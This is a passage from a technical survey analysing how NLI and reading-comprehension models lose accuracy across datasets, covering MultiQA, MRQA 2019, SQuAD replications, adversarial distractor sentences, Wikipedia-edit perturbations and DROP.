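| Correct label | Answers "entailment" | Answers "neutral" | Answers "contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (100 pairs) | 80 | 20 | 0 |
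| Neutral (100 pairs) | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Contradiction (100 pairs) | 5 | 25 | 70 |

With three labels, 80 + 50 + 70 = 200 answers are correct, so accuracy is 66.7%. Merging neutral and contradiction means the 65 confusions between them count as correct, so the same model's accuracy rises to 88.3%, with 265 correct answers.

Merging the labels also raises the score from always giving one answer, from 33.3% to 66.7%. Relative to that baseline, the model's improvement is smaller, from 50% to 65% of the way to a perfect score. If another model also got 200 right, but all 100 of its errors confused entailment with one of the other labels, its accuracy would stay at 66.7% after merging, no better than always giving one answer.

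Merging also removes the disagreement over Alabama and Mississippi, because both rules now give "not entailment". So that disagreement can't explain low scores on two-label RTE, such as the 67.5% that Arora and colleagues got from RoBERTa trained on SNLI. Either the sentences were too unfamiliar to the model, or SNLI and RTE differ over what counts as entailment.

Rescoring the SICK results with neutral and contradiction merged into one label would show how many errors come from confusing the two. But it would also count BERT's mistake about the person typing as correct, so the labelling rule wouldn't explain the whole increase in score.

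### How much annotators disagree

Even people following the same instructions often disagree. Glockner and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 on SNLI's test set, which measures agreement beyond chance. Agreement is higher on contradictions (0.77) than on entailments (0.69). Estimated human accuracy is 87.7%, below the 90.4% that BERT gets after training on SNLI.

BERT's higher score doesn't mean that it understands the sentences better than people do. One person's slips and unusual readings count as errors when they differ from the majority label. A model can learn what the majority tends to say, and it can also use cues to guess the label of a doubtful pair. Points gained from those cues may disappear on another dataset, which would widen the gap even if the model understands the clear cases equally well.

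ANLI gives a rougher measure of disagreement. Across all three rounds, 18.5% of hypotheses fooled the model according to their writers, but only 9.5% did so with a label that other people confirmed, so about half of the apparent model errors were too doubtful to use. Some of these were probably careless or dishonest attempts to earn the bonus for fooling the model. Others may resemble an example that was kept. Its passage defines melee weapons as those for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons, and the hypothesis is that they are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. Two of the three judges chose contradiction, and one chose neutral, a reasonable label because someone could throw a sword.

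### New inputs or a different rule

Testing transfer in the opposite direction can help show whether the inputs or the labelling rule changed. RoBERTa trained only on ANLI scores 86.3% on MultiNLI, compared with 90.8% after training on SNLI and MultiNLI. It would be unlikely to score so high if ANLI's labels followed a very different rule. The SNLI and MultiNLI model's fall to 31.1% on ANLI must therefore come mainly from the inputs, which were selected because they fooled similar models. The inputs are also hard in other ways. When Nie and colleagues had 500 examples from each round analysed, an average of 58% required outside knowledge or additional facts.

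The drops in accuracy between SNLI and MultiNLI also come mostly from new inputs, including the different cues in each dataset. Annotators received nearly the same instructions for both, and a better model recovers much of the loss. After training on SNLI, ESIM scores 59.2% on MultiNLI and BERT scores 75.5%. BERT's better knowledge of English wouldn't have helped this much if the two datasets' labels conflicted.

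On SICK, the same change of model raises the score only from 54.3% to 56.9%. That pattern, together with the errors that follow SNLI's rule, suggests that the labels account for a substantial part of the drop. SICK's different label proportions and its unusual sentences, many of which start with "There is no", must also contribute. Measuring each share would require relabeling SICK's pairs under SNLI's instructions and scoring the same answers again.

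## Moving from one reading comprehension dataset to another

Reading comprehension datasets differ from one another more than SNLI and MultiNLI do. SQuAD's question writers worked from a passage, while other datasets use questions from quiz shows or search engines, with passages added afterwards.

Talmor and Berant (2019), in *MULTIQA*, measured how well training on one such dataset prepares a model for another. They classed ten datasets by the source of the passages, the source of the questions, and whether the makers meant the questions to need several steps of reasoning:

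| Dataset | Examples | Passages | Questions | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 108,000 | Wikipedia | Crowdworkers | No |
| NewsQA | 120,000 | News articles | Crowdworkers | No |
| SearchQA | 140,000 | Web snippets | A television quiz show | No |
| TriviaQA | 95,000 | Web snippets | Trivia websites | No |
| HotpotQA | 113,000 | Wikipedia | Crowdworkers | Yes |
| DROP | 96,000 | Wikipedia | Crowdworkers | Yes |
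| WikiHop | 51,000 | Wikipedia | A database | Yes |
| CWQ | 35,000 | Web snippets | Database queries that workers reworded | Yes |
| ComQA | 11,000 | Web snippets | A community question site | No |
| CQ | 2,000 | Web snippets | Google searches | No |

Web snippets are the short extracts a search engine shows for each result. SearchQA has about 50 of them per question. TriviaQA also has a version with Wikipedia pages, and Talmor and Berant treated that version as a separate dataset.

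Talmor and Berant trained on exactly 75,000 examples from each of the first five datasets, so that differences in size couldn't explain the results. They used the other five as tests. The models were DocQA, a recurrent network that uses GloVe embeddings, and the smaller version of BERT. Both answer by selecting a span of text from the passage. Many passages are too long for either model to process at once, so they cut them into pieces, ran the model on each piece and took the highest-scoring span.

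### What BERT loses on another dataset

These are some of BERT's exact match scores. The last row gives the score after training on the test's own dataset.

| Training data | SQuAD | NewsQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA (snippets) | HotpotQA | WikiHop | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | – | 31.8 | 8.4 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| NewsQA | 60.4 | – | 10.1 | 37.6 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| SearchQA | 23.3 | 12.7 | – | 53.2 | 5.2 | 12.4 | 2.8 |
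| TriviaQA (snippets) | 36.3 | 18.8 | 39.2 | – | 8.8 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| HotpotQA | 54.5 | 25.6 | 19.6 | 37.3 | – | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| Same as the test | 78.0 | 46.0 | 52.2 | 60.7 | 24.2 | 52.9 | 17.9 |

A model trained on SQuAD scores 78.0 on SQuAD and 31.8 on NewsQA, a gap of 46.2 points. But a model trained on NewsQA scores only 46.0 on NewsQA, so 32.0 points of the gap reflect a harder test and 14.2 come from training on a different dataset. On WikiHop, a model trained on SQuAD scores 48.3 points lower than one trained on WikiHop.

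Talmor and Berant report that models lose an average of 31.5% of the score they would get by training on the target dataset, when the best source dataset is used for each test. Training only on SQuAD leads to a larger loss, which averages 54% for BERT over the ten other tests, counting the two versions of TriviaQA separately.

In one case, BERT did better on a dataset after training on a different one. It scored 35.4 on CQ after training on TriviaQA's snippets, compared with 30.8 after training on CQ itself, which has only 1,300 training examples.

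Exact match probably makes some of the losses look worse than they are, because it depends on each dataset's conventions for where an answer begins and ends. On NewsQA, people score only 46.5 on exact match but 69.4 on F1. A larger BERT that Talmor and Berant trained on five datasets, including NewsQA, scored 52.3 and 67.4. It beat people only on exact match, though Talmor and Berant describe the result as surpassing human performance. The model may have learned which words NewsQA's answerers usually included. A model trained only on SQuAD couldn't have learned this, so it can find the right fact in a news article and still score zero on exact match for that question.

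### Three causes

Talmor and Berant attribute poor transfer to differences in the language of the passages, the language of the questions, and the kind of reasoning or linguistic phenomenon that each dataset tests.

TriviaQA gives the cleanest evidence about passages, because the same questions come with Google snippets, Bing snippets or Wikipedia pages. BERT's exact match scores were:

| Passages in training | Tested with Google snippets | Tested with Bing snippets | Tested with Wikipedia pages |
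|---|---|---|---|
| Google snippets | 60.7 | 53.6 | 43.3 |
| Bing snippets | 57.2 | 53.1 | 39.9 |
| Wikipedia pages | 48.4 | 44.6 | 50.1 |
| All three | 67.7 | 54.4 | 54.7 |

Switching search engines makes little difference, and the model trained on Google snippets does slightly better on Bing snippets than the one trained on Bing's. Moving between snippets and Wikipedia lowers scores by 7 to 12 points. The questions are the same, so they can't explain the drop, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the passages' wording. Search engines pick snippets that match the question, so snippets also differ from encyclopedia pages in length and in how often they repeat the answer.

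Pretraining on similar text seems to help with unfamiliar passages. On datasets it hadn't trained on, BERT's exact match scores were on average 21.2% higher than DocQA's in relative terms. BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, and when both models trained on SQuAD, its advantage on TriviaQA was 12.5 points with Wikipedia pages but only 5.8 with Google snippets.

Talmor and Berant compare HotpotQA with WikiHop to examine the effect of question wording. Both datasets require several steps of reasoning over Wikipedia paragraphs, but HotpotQA's questions are in ordinary English, while a WikiHop question is a name and a relation from a database, like "Marie Curie, place of birth". BERT scores 10.2 on WikiHop after training on HotpotQA and 52.9 after training on WikiHop.

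Fine-tuning on at most 15,000 WikiHop examples removed most of this loss. For example, a model first trained on TriviaQA with Wikipedia pages went from 12.6 to 50.0. Talmor and Berant conclude that the problem was the mismatch in question language, not the model. The result shows that BERT can learn WikiHop, but BERT trained on WikiHop alone did slightly better than the model trained on TriviaQA first. If the question format had been the only thing missing, the earlier reading comprehension training should have helped. The WikiHop examples may also have taught the model other things, including any cues that the dataset contains.

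The third cause is clearest when a model moves from SQuAD to DROP. Crowdworkers wrote the questions in both datasets about Wikipedia paragraphs, but DROP's questions require quantitative reasoning. BERT trained on SQuAD scores 5.5 on DROP. Training it on DROP raises the score only to 17.9, partly because just 33,573 of DROP's 96,000 examples have an answer that a model can select from the passage.

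### Measuring how similar two datasets are

Talmor and Berant turned the scores into a measure of similarity between datasets. Let P12 be the score after training on dataset 1 and testing on dataset 2, and let P2 be the score after training and testing on dataset 2. Then

F = P12 / P2 + P21 / P1

Each term is a model's score when trained on the other dataset, divided by its score when trained on the target dataset. This division corrects for one test being harder than the other. If the datasets were interchangeable, F would be 2.

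For SQuAD and NewsQA, F is 31.8/46.0 + 60.4/78.0 = 0.69 + 0.77, or about 1.47. For SQuAD and SearchQA, it is 8.4/52.2 + 23.3/78.0 = 0.16 + 0.30, or about 0.46. When Talmor and Berant had trained on only one of the two datasets, they had only one of the two ratios, so they doubled it.

They used F to draw a map of the datasets. An algorithm treats each pair of datasets as joined by a spring that pulls harder when F is higher, and positions them accordingly. Datasets that use web snippets ended up close together, as did those with questions written by crowdworkers, while WikiHop and DROP were far from most others.

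Talmor and Berant also conclude that performance drops as more of the three differences accumulate. The same calculation for more pairs mostly agrees:

| Pair | What differs | F |
|---|---|---|
| SearchQA and TriviaQA (snippets) | None of the three | 1.63 |
| SQuAD and NewsQA | Passages | 1.47 |
| SQuAD and HotpotQA | Reasoning | 1.19 |
| HotpotQA and SearchQA | All three | 0.59 |
| SQuAD and SearchQA | Passages and questions | 0.46 |

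The order of the last two rows doesn't fit that rule. One possible reason is that Talmor and Berant used a version of HotpotQA in which a search system retrieves ten paragraphs for each question. This version resembles SearchQA in a way the three categories don't capture, since both require a model to find the answer among several texts.

F also doesn't show whether transfer works better in one direction than the other. A model trained on HotpotQA gets 70% of the score on SQuAD that a model trained on SQuAD gets. In the other direction, the figure is only 49%. F depends on the model as well as the data. For SQuAD and NewsQA, it is 1.47 with BERT but 1.26 with DocQA, so two datasets can become more similar by this measure just because the model improves.

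### Training on several datasets

A developer who doesn't know what questions users will ask can't pick the closest dataset in advance. Talmor and Berant therefore took 15,000 examples from each of the five large datasets, keeping the total at 75,000. A model trained on this mixture scored only 3.7% lower on average than one trained on the best single dataset for each test set. On ComQA, BERT did better with the mixture (30.9) than with any single dataset (28.6 at most).

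Adding more data to the mixture helped, but not by much. Talmor and Berant report that exact match on the five small datasets improved by 26% on average when they went from about 37,000 examples to 375,000:

| Mixed training examples | CQ | CWQ | ComQA | WikiHop | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37,000 | 30.9 | 17.7 | 28.4 | 12.3 | 6.3 |
| 75,000 | 34.0 | 18.2 | 30.9 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| 375,000 | 36.1 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 13.3 | 11.3 |
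| Target dataset only | 30.8 | 27.1 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 17.9 |

Most of that 26% average increase comes from DROP, where a 5-point rise from a very low starting score is a 79% increase. Without DROP, the average is 13%. Ten times as much data raised scores by 3.4 points on average, but scores on ComQA and WikiHop remained far below those of models trained on those datasets.

Other datasets are more useful when some target examples are also available. Talmor and Berant trained models on one dataset, then fine-tuned them on up to 15,000 examples of another. This improved exact match by 21% for DocQA and 7% for BERT compared with training on the target examples alone. To reach 95% of the score they got with all 75,000 target examples, models needed 49% of those examples if they were first trained on another dataset, and 86% if they were not. But in half of the ten cases tested, training on the target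 alone worked better after 30,000 to 50,000 examples.

The larger BERT trained on all 375,000 examples beat the same model trained only on the target dataset, for every dataset compared. On NewsQA, F1 rose 2 points, from 66.2 to 68.2. On CQ, with further fine-tuning on that dataset's few examples, it rose nearly 14 points, from 32.8 to 46.6. F1 also rose from 66.3 to 73.1 on a version of SQuAD with a misleading sentence added to each passage.

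On ComQA and WikiHop, models scored much higher after training on a smaller number of examples from the same dataset than after training on 375,000 examples from other datasets, so a lack of examples can't be the only problem. Talmor and Berant suggest that dataset size, rather than the model, is the main bottleneck in many language tasks, but their results support a narrower claim.

Adding more varied training data may help more than adding similar data. *Cuckoo* (2025) reports few-shot scores for a model first trained on a collection of reading comprehension datasets, and for one that also learned to extract spans from a much wider range of text. The broader training raised the score from 80.1 to 86.6 on SQuAD and from 54.5 to 64.6 on DROP. It made the training data both larger and more varied, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

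### The MRQA 2019 shared task

The collection that *Cuckoo* started from comes from a competition. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, converted 18 datasets to one format and divided them into three groups of six:

- For training, competitors had SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The last pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia passages.
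- For development, they had examples from BioASQ (biomedical abstracts), DROP, DuoRC (film plots), RACE (English exams), RelationExtraction and TextbookQA. They could check their progress on these examples but not train on them.
- The last six were BioProcess, ComplexWebQuestions, MCTest, QAMR, QAST and TREC. Competitors didn't know which datasets these were.

The final ranking used average F1 over 12 test sets, one from each dataset in the second and third groups.

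The common format removed some of the differences that Talmor and Berant had studied. Every answer had to be a span of the passage, so Fisch and colleagues kept only the DROP questions whose answers were spans. They removed the wrong options from multiple-choice questions and cut every passage to its first 800 tokens. The competition therefore mainly tested new passages and new kinds of question, while the form of the answer stayed the same.

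Ten teams entered. The baselines were two sizes of BERT, trained on up to 75,000 examples from each training dataset. These are the baselines and four of the entries, with average F1 scores:

| System | Pretrained model | Training datasets | Development datasets | Hidden datasets | All 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net | XLNet and ERNIE 2.0 | 84.1 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 72.5 |
| Delphi | XLNet | 82.3 | 66.9 | 74.6 | 70.8 |
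| HLTC | XLNet | 81.0 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| CLER | BERT-Large | 80.2 | 62.5 | 69.7 | 66.1 |
| Baseline | BERT-Large | 76.3 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| Baseline | BERT-Base | 74.7 | 54.6 | 62.4 | 58.5 |

Baidu's D-Net won, scoring 10.7 points above the better baseline. Its designers tried further pretraining on science questions and search snippets, and training on entailment and reading comprehension together, but the final system uses neither. It just combines the predictions of two strong pretrained models. The top three entries all used XLNet, and Fisch and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the choice of pretrained model.

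The choice of training examples helped too. Apple's team, Delphi, found that models trained on SearchQA or TriviaQA did relatively badly on the evaluation sets, so they used fewer examples from those two. They also trained on pieces of text that don't contain the answer. The baseline was trained only on pieces with the answer, but at test time it had to process every piece of a long passage. Fixing this mismatch raised scores by up to 1.5 points on the development datasets and up to 4 on the training datasets.

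D-Net improved on the baseline mostly by being a better model in general. It beat the baseline by 7.8 points on the training datasets and by 10.7 on the 12 tests, so the gap between the two narrowed by only 2.9 points, from 14.5 to 11.6. The gains also varied by test, with F1 rising from 43.5 to 61.5 on DROP but only from 84.7 to 89.0 on RelationExtraction.

Every system in the table, including the baselines, scores higher on the hidden datasets than on the development ones, so the hidden datasets must be easier for these models. We also can't tell how much of the 14.5-point gap comes from harder tests and how much from the wrong training data, as we can for SQuAD and NewsQA, because Fisch and colleagues don't report what BERT-Large would score after full training on each of the 12 target datasets.

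Fine-tuning BERT-Large on the development examples (674 to 2,948 per dataset) raised its average F1 on the six datasets by 4.6 points, less than half of D-Net's 11.5-point lead. The fine-tuned model caught up with D-Net only on RelationExtraction. That dataset's questions come from templates and cover a limited number of relations, so a few examples can teach a model a good deal about the rest.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

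Researchers still use these datasets, often to test methods for training small models. In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) distilled T5 and Qwen2.5 students on 16 to 256 examples from Natural Questions, using teachers trained on the full dataset. With standard distillation, F1 on DROP, DuoRC and RelationExtraction averaged 53.4 for the T5 students and 57.1 for the Qwen2.5 students. When they replaced half of the training examples with copies whose passages they had edited to support a different answer, these averages rose by at most about one point.

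Scores depended far more on the test set than on the training method. With standard distillation on 16 examples, the Qwen2.5 student scored 85.3 on RelationExtraction, 49.6 on DROP and 41.7 on DuoRC. Passages average 30 tokens in RelationExtraction and 681 in DuoRC. DuoRC's passages are film plot summaries, and the people who wrote the questions had read a different summary of the same film.

*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* reports larger losses for students trained on SQuAD v2, the version with unanswerable questions. The paper also trained students on examples that a language model had rewritten in several ways without changing the answer. The F1 scores were:

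| Student | Training | SQuAD v2 | NewsQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Standard | 70.6 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | With rewritten examples | 51.5 | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Standard | 75.5 | 16.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 | With rewritten examples | 48.0 | 19.5 | 57.1 |

After standard training, DeBERTa does better on NewsQA than on Natural Questions, while Qwen does better on Natural Questions, so neither test is harder for both models. DeBERTa scores 31 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD v2 after standard training, but 3 points higher after training on the rewritten examples. More than half of that change comes from DeBERTa getting worse at SQuAD v2.

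These results may have more to do with how often the students decline to answer than with how well they read. About half of the questions in SQuAD v2's development set have no answer, so a student that never declined could score at most about 50, and both students trained on rewritten examples score close to that. If they had stopped declining, they would also score higher on any test where most questions have answers. Counting how often each student declines would show whether this explanation is right.

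Neither paper compares its student models with ones trained on the target dataset. *Scalable In-context Ranking with Generative Models* (2025) makes that comparison for a related task, choosing from a list the passage that answers a question. The figures are the percentage of questions for which a Mistral model ranked a correct passage first. MS MARCO is a dataset of web searches.

| Training | Tested on Natural Questions | Tested on MS MARCO |
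|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 13.1 |
| Natural Questions | 76.2 | 18.2 |
| MS MARCO | 62.0 | 29.1 |

Training on a different reading comprehension dataset is better than no training. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) generally found the same for Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on one reasoning dataset and tested on a similar one.

Talmor and Berant's formula gives 62.0/76.2 + 18.2/29.1, or about 1.44, for the two ranking datasets, almost the same as for SQuAD and NewsQA. But the Mistral model could already do part of the task before training. Its untrained scores give 1.02 in the same formula, so much of the apparent similarity does not come from training on either dataset. For a model like this, the share of the training benefit that carries over is more informative. Mistral gains 32.7 points on Natural Questions when trained on it directly, and 18.5 points, or 57% as much, when trained on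 MS MARCO. In the other direction, the share is 32%.

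## Changing the passages, the questions or the reasoning required

NewsQA differs from SQuAD in its passages, its question writers and its rules for choosing answers, so it is hard to tell which difference makes a model trained on SQuAD do badly on NewsQA. Researchers can narrow down the cause by repeating SQuAD's procedure with one part changed, or by taking existing questions and editing only the passage or the question's wording.

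### SQuAD's procedure on new texts

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated the collection of SQuAD four times. They used the original interface, instructions, worker qualifications and time limits, and adjusted the pay for inflation. Only the source of the passages differed:

- Wikipedia articles from the same list of 10,000 that SQuAD's makers used, with the text as it stood in about June 2016
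- New York Times articles from 2015
- Reddit posts from January 2016
- Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products

They matched the passage lengths to SQuAD's and collected between 7,938 and 10,065 questions for each set. Then they tested over 100 models submitted to SQuAD's public leaderboard.

The new Wikipedia set is a control. Let F(S) be a model's F1 on the old test set, and F(D) its expected F1 over all the examples that the old process could produce. F(S′) and F(D′) are the same quantities for a new test set. Then

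F(S) − F(S′) = [F(S) − F(D)] + [F(D) − F(D′)] + [F(D′) − F(S′)]

The first bracket is positive if years of competition have tuned the models to the specific questions in the old test set. The second is the effect of changing the generating process. The third is luck in sampling the new questions, which is small with thousands of them. On new Wikipedia passages the second bracket should be close to zero, so a large drop there would mean that the models had been tuned to the old questions. The average difference was only 1.5 points, which rules out this tuning as the main reason for larger drops elsewhere.

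On the other texts, the models' F1 fell by an average of 3.8 points for the New York Times, 14.0 for Reddit and 17.4 for Amazon. For comparison, the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 of SQuAD's training examples. Their own F1 fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. Here are some of the results, where BiDAF is a popular recurrent network from 2016:

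| Reader | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |

People also lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia set, so the change from Wikipedia to product reviews lowered their score by only 0.3 points, compared with 10.0 points for BERT-Large.

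Better models lose fewer F1 points on Amazon, from 21.0 for BiDAF down to 9.2 for XLNet-123. This doesn't necessarily make them more robust, because they also have fewer errors to start with. If we measure the error rate as 100 minus F1, it rises from 22.8 to 43.8 for BiDAF, a factor of 1.9, and from 5.1 to 14.3 for XLNet-123, a factor of 2.8. XLNet-123 is more accurate on both sets, but its error rate is more sensitive to the change of text.

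XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 points of exact match on New York Times articles, far more than XLNet-123. The much larger drop in exact match suggests that XLNet usually found the right part of the article but started or ended its answer in the wrong place.

The new sets' different mix of question types explains little of the drop in models' scores. Miller and colleagues sorted questions into types, measured a model's F1 on each type, and reweighted those scores by how common each type is in the new set. Differences in the reasoning required explained almost none of the drops, and differences in the type of answer or in sentence structure explained only a small part. For example, questions that need world knowledge to connect their wording with the passage's make up 8% of a SQuAD sample but 19% of an Amazon one. Even if a model scored 20 points lower on these than on other questions,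 the larger share would reduce its average by only about 2 points.

Models must therefore do worse on Amazon questions than on SQuAD questions of the same type. Miller and colleagues attribute this entirely to the source text. Their procedure supports that, but workers also ask different things about a kitchen gadget review than about an encyclopedia article, so the experiment doesn't separate the difficulty of reading reviews from the difficulty of the questions asked about them.

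Models trained on several datasets didn't reliably do better. Delphi, from the MRQA competition, beat every SQuAD model on the Reddit and Amazon test sets. But many other MRQA entries were hardly more robust than SQuAD models with similar scores.

### Adding a sentence that resembles the answer

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, kept SQuAD's passages and questions but added one misleading sentence to the end of each passage. They made the sentences in four steps:

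1. A program changes the question so that the old answer no longer fits. It replaces words with antonyms from WordNet, and replaces names and numbers with others that have similar word vectors. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. The program picks a false answer of the same type from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
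3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers correct the grammar independently, and three more reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the right answer.

In the main test, the program tries every surviving version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. The average F1 of sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but this exaggerates how much the sentences confused them, because people make occasional mistakes on any passage and the test counts the worst of up to five attempts. With a single sentence chosen at random, people's F1 fell by only 3.4 points, to 89.2, while the models' average fell by 28.8 points, to 46.6.

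Jia and Liang examined four of the models more closely and found that 96.6% of the models' new errors were answers taken from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% of people's new errors.

A likely reason is that SQuAD's workers wrote each question while looking at its answer, and most paragraphs probably have no other sentence that resembles the question as closely as the one containing the answer. A model can therefore do well on SQuAD by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question and selecting a phrase of the right type. The errors of a BiDAF system support this explanation. Of the questions it still answered correctly after the sentence was added, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong because of the added sentence. Schlegel and colleagues call this weakness semantic over-stability, meaning that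 a model keeps relying on familiar words to choose its answer when the meaning around them has changed.

In a harsher test, a search program built ten-word strings, often gibberish, to lower the models' scores as much as possible. The four models averaged 6.7 F1. The search checks the model's probabilities many times for each question, so the result describes the worst case, not the errors users would normally see.

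Jia and Liang also retrained BiDAF on passages with added sentences, and its F1 on the main test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the added sentence to the beginning of the passage and used different false answers. On this version the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than a model trained only on SQuAD, which scored 34.3. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid certain answers. Similarly, BERT learned to treat passive premises as "not entailed" after training on HANS templates.

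### Passages that Wikipedia's editors changed

In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) used changes that people had made to passages for their own reasons rather than to test models. They searched the revision histories of the Wikipedia articles behind nine datasets and replaced each passage with an edited version of the same paragraph. They kept an edited passage only if all the reference answers to at least one of its questions still appeared in it.

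This made little difference on SQuAD. Sixteen fine-tuned BERT-type models lost at most 1.0% of their F1 on the original version (0.9 points for a model that scored 90) and at most 1.5% on the version with unanswerable questions. Most of the larger language models lost similarly little.

The location of an edit mattered more than the kind of edit. Among answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases where every model stayed correct, but in only 34.5% of the cases where at least one model failed. The kind of edit didn't predict which passages caused errors. A model could fail after an edit that tidied the prose, or do better after vandalism.

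Some edits work much like Jia and Liang's sentences. One paragraph listed well-known graduates of the University of Chicago, including Jon Corzine, a former chief executive of Goldman Sachs. An editor added more names, including a former chief operating officer of the bank. When asked which Goldman Sachs chief executive had attended the university, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 answered Corzine before the edit and the former chief operating officer after it.

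Wu and colleagues also built harder sets from the questions on which fine-tuned models had failed. They chose which version of a paragraph to call the original by checking which order produced more failures. GPT-4o fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on the set made from the first version of SQuAD. This is some evidence that different kinds of model make the same mistakes, but the drop could also come from bad questions. When people checked 210 of the fine-tuned models' failures on the other version of SQuAD, they could still find the right answer in only 86%. If the harder set has a similar share of bad questions, a careful reader could lose as much as GPT-4o did.

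The largest effect was on DROP, where 13 language models lost an average of 22.24% of their score.

### Questions that require counting and arithmetic

In *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) set out to collect questions that a reader can't answer by finding one matching sentence. They gathered about 7,000 Wikipedia passages with many numbers in them, mostly reports of American football games and articles about history. Crowdworkers saw examples of questions that involve addition or subtraction, finding the largest or smallest item, counting, selection, and comparison. They then wrote their own, and the interface accepted a question only if BiDAF got it wrong. This produced 96,567 questions, whose answers can be numbers, dates or one or more phrases.

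One passage describes a painting that sold for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million. The question asks how many dollars above the estimate it sold for. The answer, 4,300,000, doesn't appear in the passage, so a reader has to find both amounts and subtract. BiDAF found a relevant amount but didn't subtract, and answered "$16.3 million".

Here are the original F1 scores on the test set. DROP's F1 gives no credit for an answer with the wrong number, even if other words match.

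| Reader | F1 |
|---|---|
| BiDAF | 27.5 |
| BERT | 32.7 |
| NAQANet | 47.0 |
| People | 96.4 |

The models in this table were trained on DROP, so their low scores aren't a failure to transfer from another dataset. In Talmor and Berant's experiments, BERT trained only on SQuAD did far worse on DROP. Schlegel and colleagues point out that a test that comes with training data can show whether a type of model can learn an ability at all.

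BERT could only select text from the passage, so it couldn't give an answer that didn't appear there. On the development set, its F1 was 70.1 on questions answered by a single phrase but 14.8 on questions answered by a number. The number questions make up 62% of the set and account for about four fifths of the points BERT lost. Its overall F1 of 32.7 therefore mostly measures what its output layer can express, and only partly how well it reads.

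Dua and colleagues built NAQANet to try to remove this limit. It predicts the type of answer, then selects a phrase from the passage or the question, chooses a count from 0 to 9, or does arithmetic. For arithmetic, it gives every number in the passage a plus, a minus or a zero and adds up the results. In the painting example, it would need a plus for 16.3 million, a minus for 12 million and a zero for any other number. Its F1 on number questions was 44.2, three times BERT's. On questions answered by a single phrase, it scored 64.6, slightly below BERT, which benefited from more pretraining.

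Dua and colleagues looked for cues by hiding half of the input. A model given only the questions scored 8.6, and one given only the passages scored 2.3. These low scores are weak evidence that DROP is free of cues, because the model they used could only select text too. If most questions beginning "How many field goals" had the answer 3, for instance, it could not have used that pattern.

Computed answers also make the 22.24% drop in Wu and colleagues' study harder to interpret. Their filter checks that the old answer still appears in the edited passage, which works reasonably well for a phrase but not for a number that the reader has to calculate. Suppose a passage gives a score of 24 to 10, and the question asks for the winning margin. If an editor corrects 24 to 27, the right answer changes from 14 to 17. But if the passage also mentions a 14-yard pass, the filter will find "14" and keep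 the question with its old answer, so a model that subtracts correctly will be marked wrong.

Nobody has reported how often this happens, because Wu and colleagues had people check only SQuAD questions. They conclude that natural edits significantly impair the models' ability to reason with numbers. That may be true, but the result doesn't establish it. The losses also varied widely, from 7.8% for one small Llama model to 43.2% for a smaller one. The average loss on HotpotQA, which also requires several reasoning steps but usually has a phrase as its answer, was only 4.7%.

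A relative loss doesn't show how well these models do on DROP. A model that falls from 90 to 70 and one that falls from 18 to 14 have both lost 22%. Wu and colleagues give no absolute scores, so we can't tell where the 13 models fall between NAQANet's 47.0 and people's 96.4. We can't estimate their scores from BERT's 2019 score either, because a language model that writes its answer freely can produce a number that isn't in the passage. The models are also small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters.

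### Rewriting the questions

*ORB* (Dua, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2019) introduced a public evaluation server that tests a single model on seven reading comprehension datasets, including DROP, and on questions that a program has rewritten. Dua was also the first author of the 2019 paper that introduced DROP.

ORB leaves out multiple-choice datasets and those where a system has to search for the passage. These are the seven it includes, with a baseline model's exact match on each development set:

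| Dataset | What a reader has to do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Find a phrase in a Wikipedia paragraph | 68.0 |
| NewsQA | Find a phrase in a news article | 29.3 |
| DuoRC | Answer from one film summary a question written from another | 25.7 |
| Quoref | Work out which person or thing a pronoun refers to | 34.5 |
| DROP | Count, compare or calculate | 19.1 |
| ROPES | Apply a passage about causes and effects to a new situation | 40.0 |
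| NarrativeQA | Follow the events in a plot summary | – |

People wrote NarrativeQA's answers in their own words, so exact match isn't a suitable way to score them. The baseline scored 0.52 on a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

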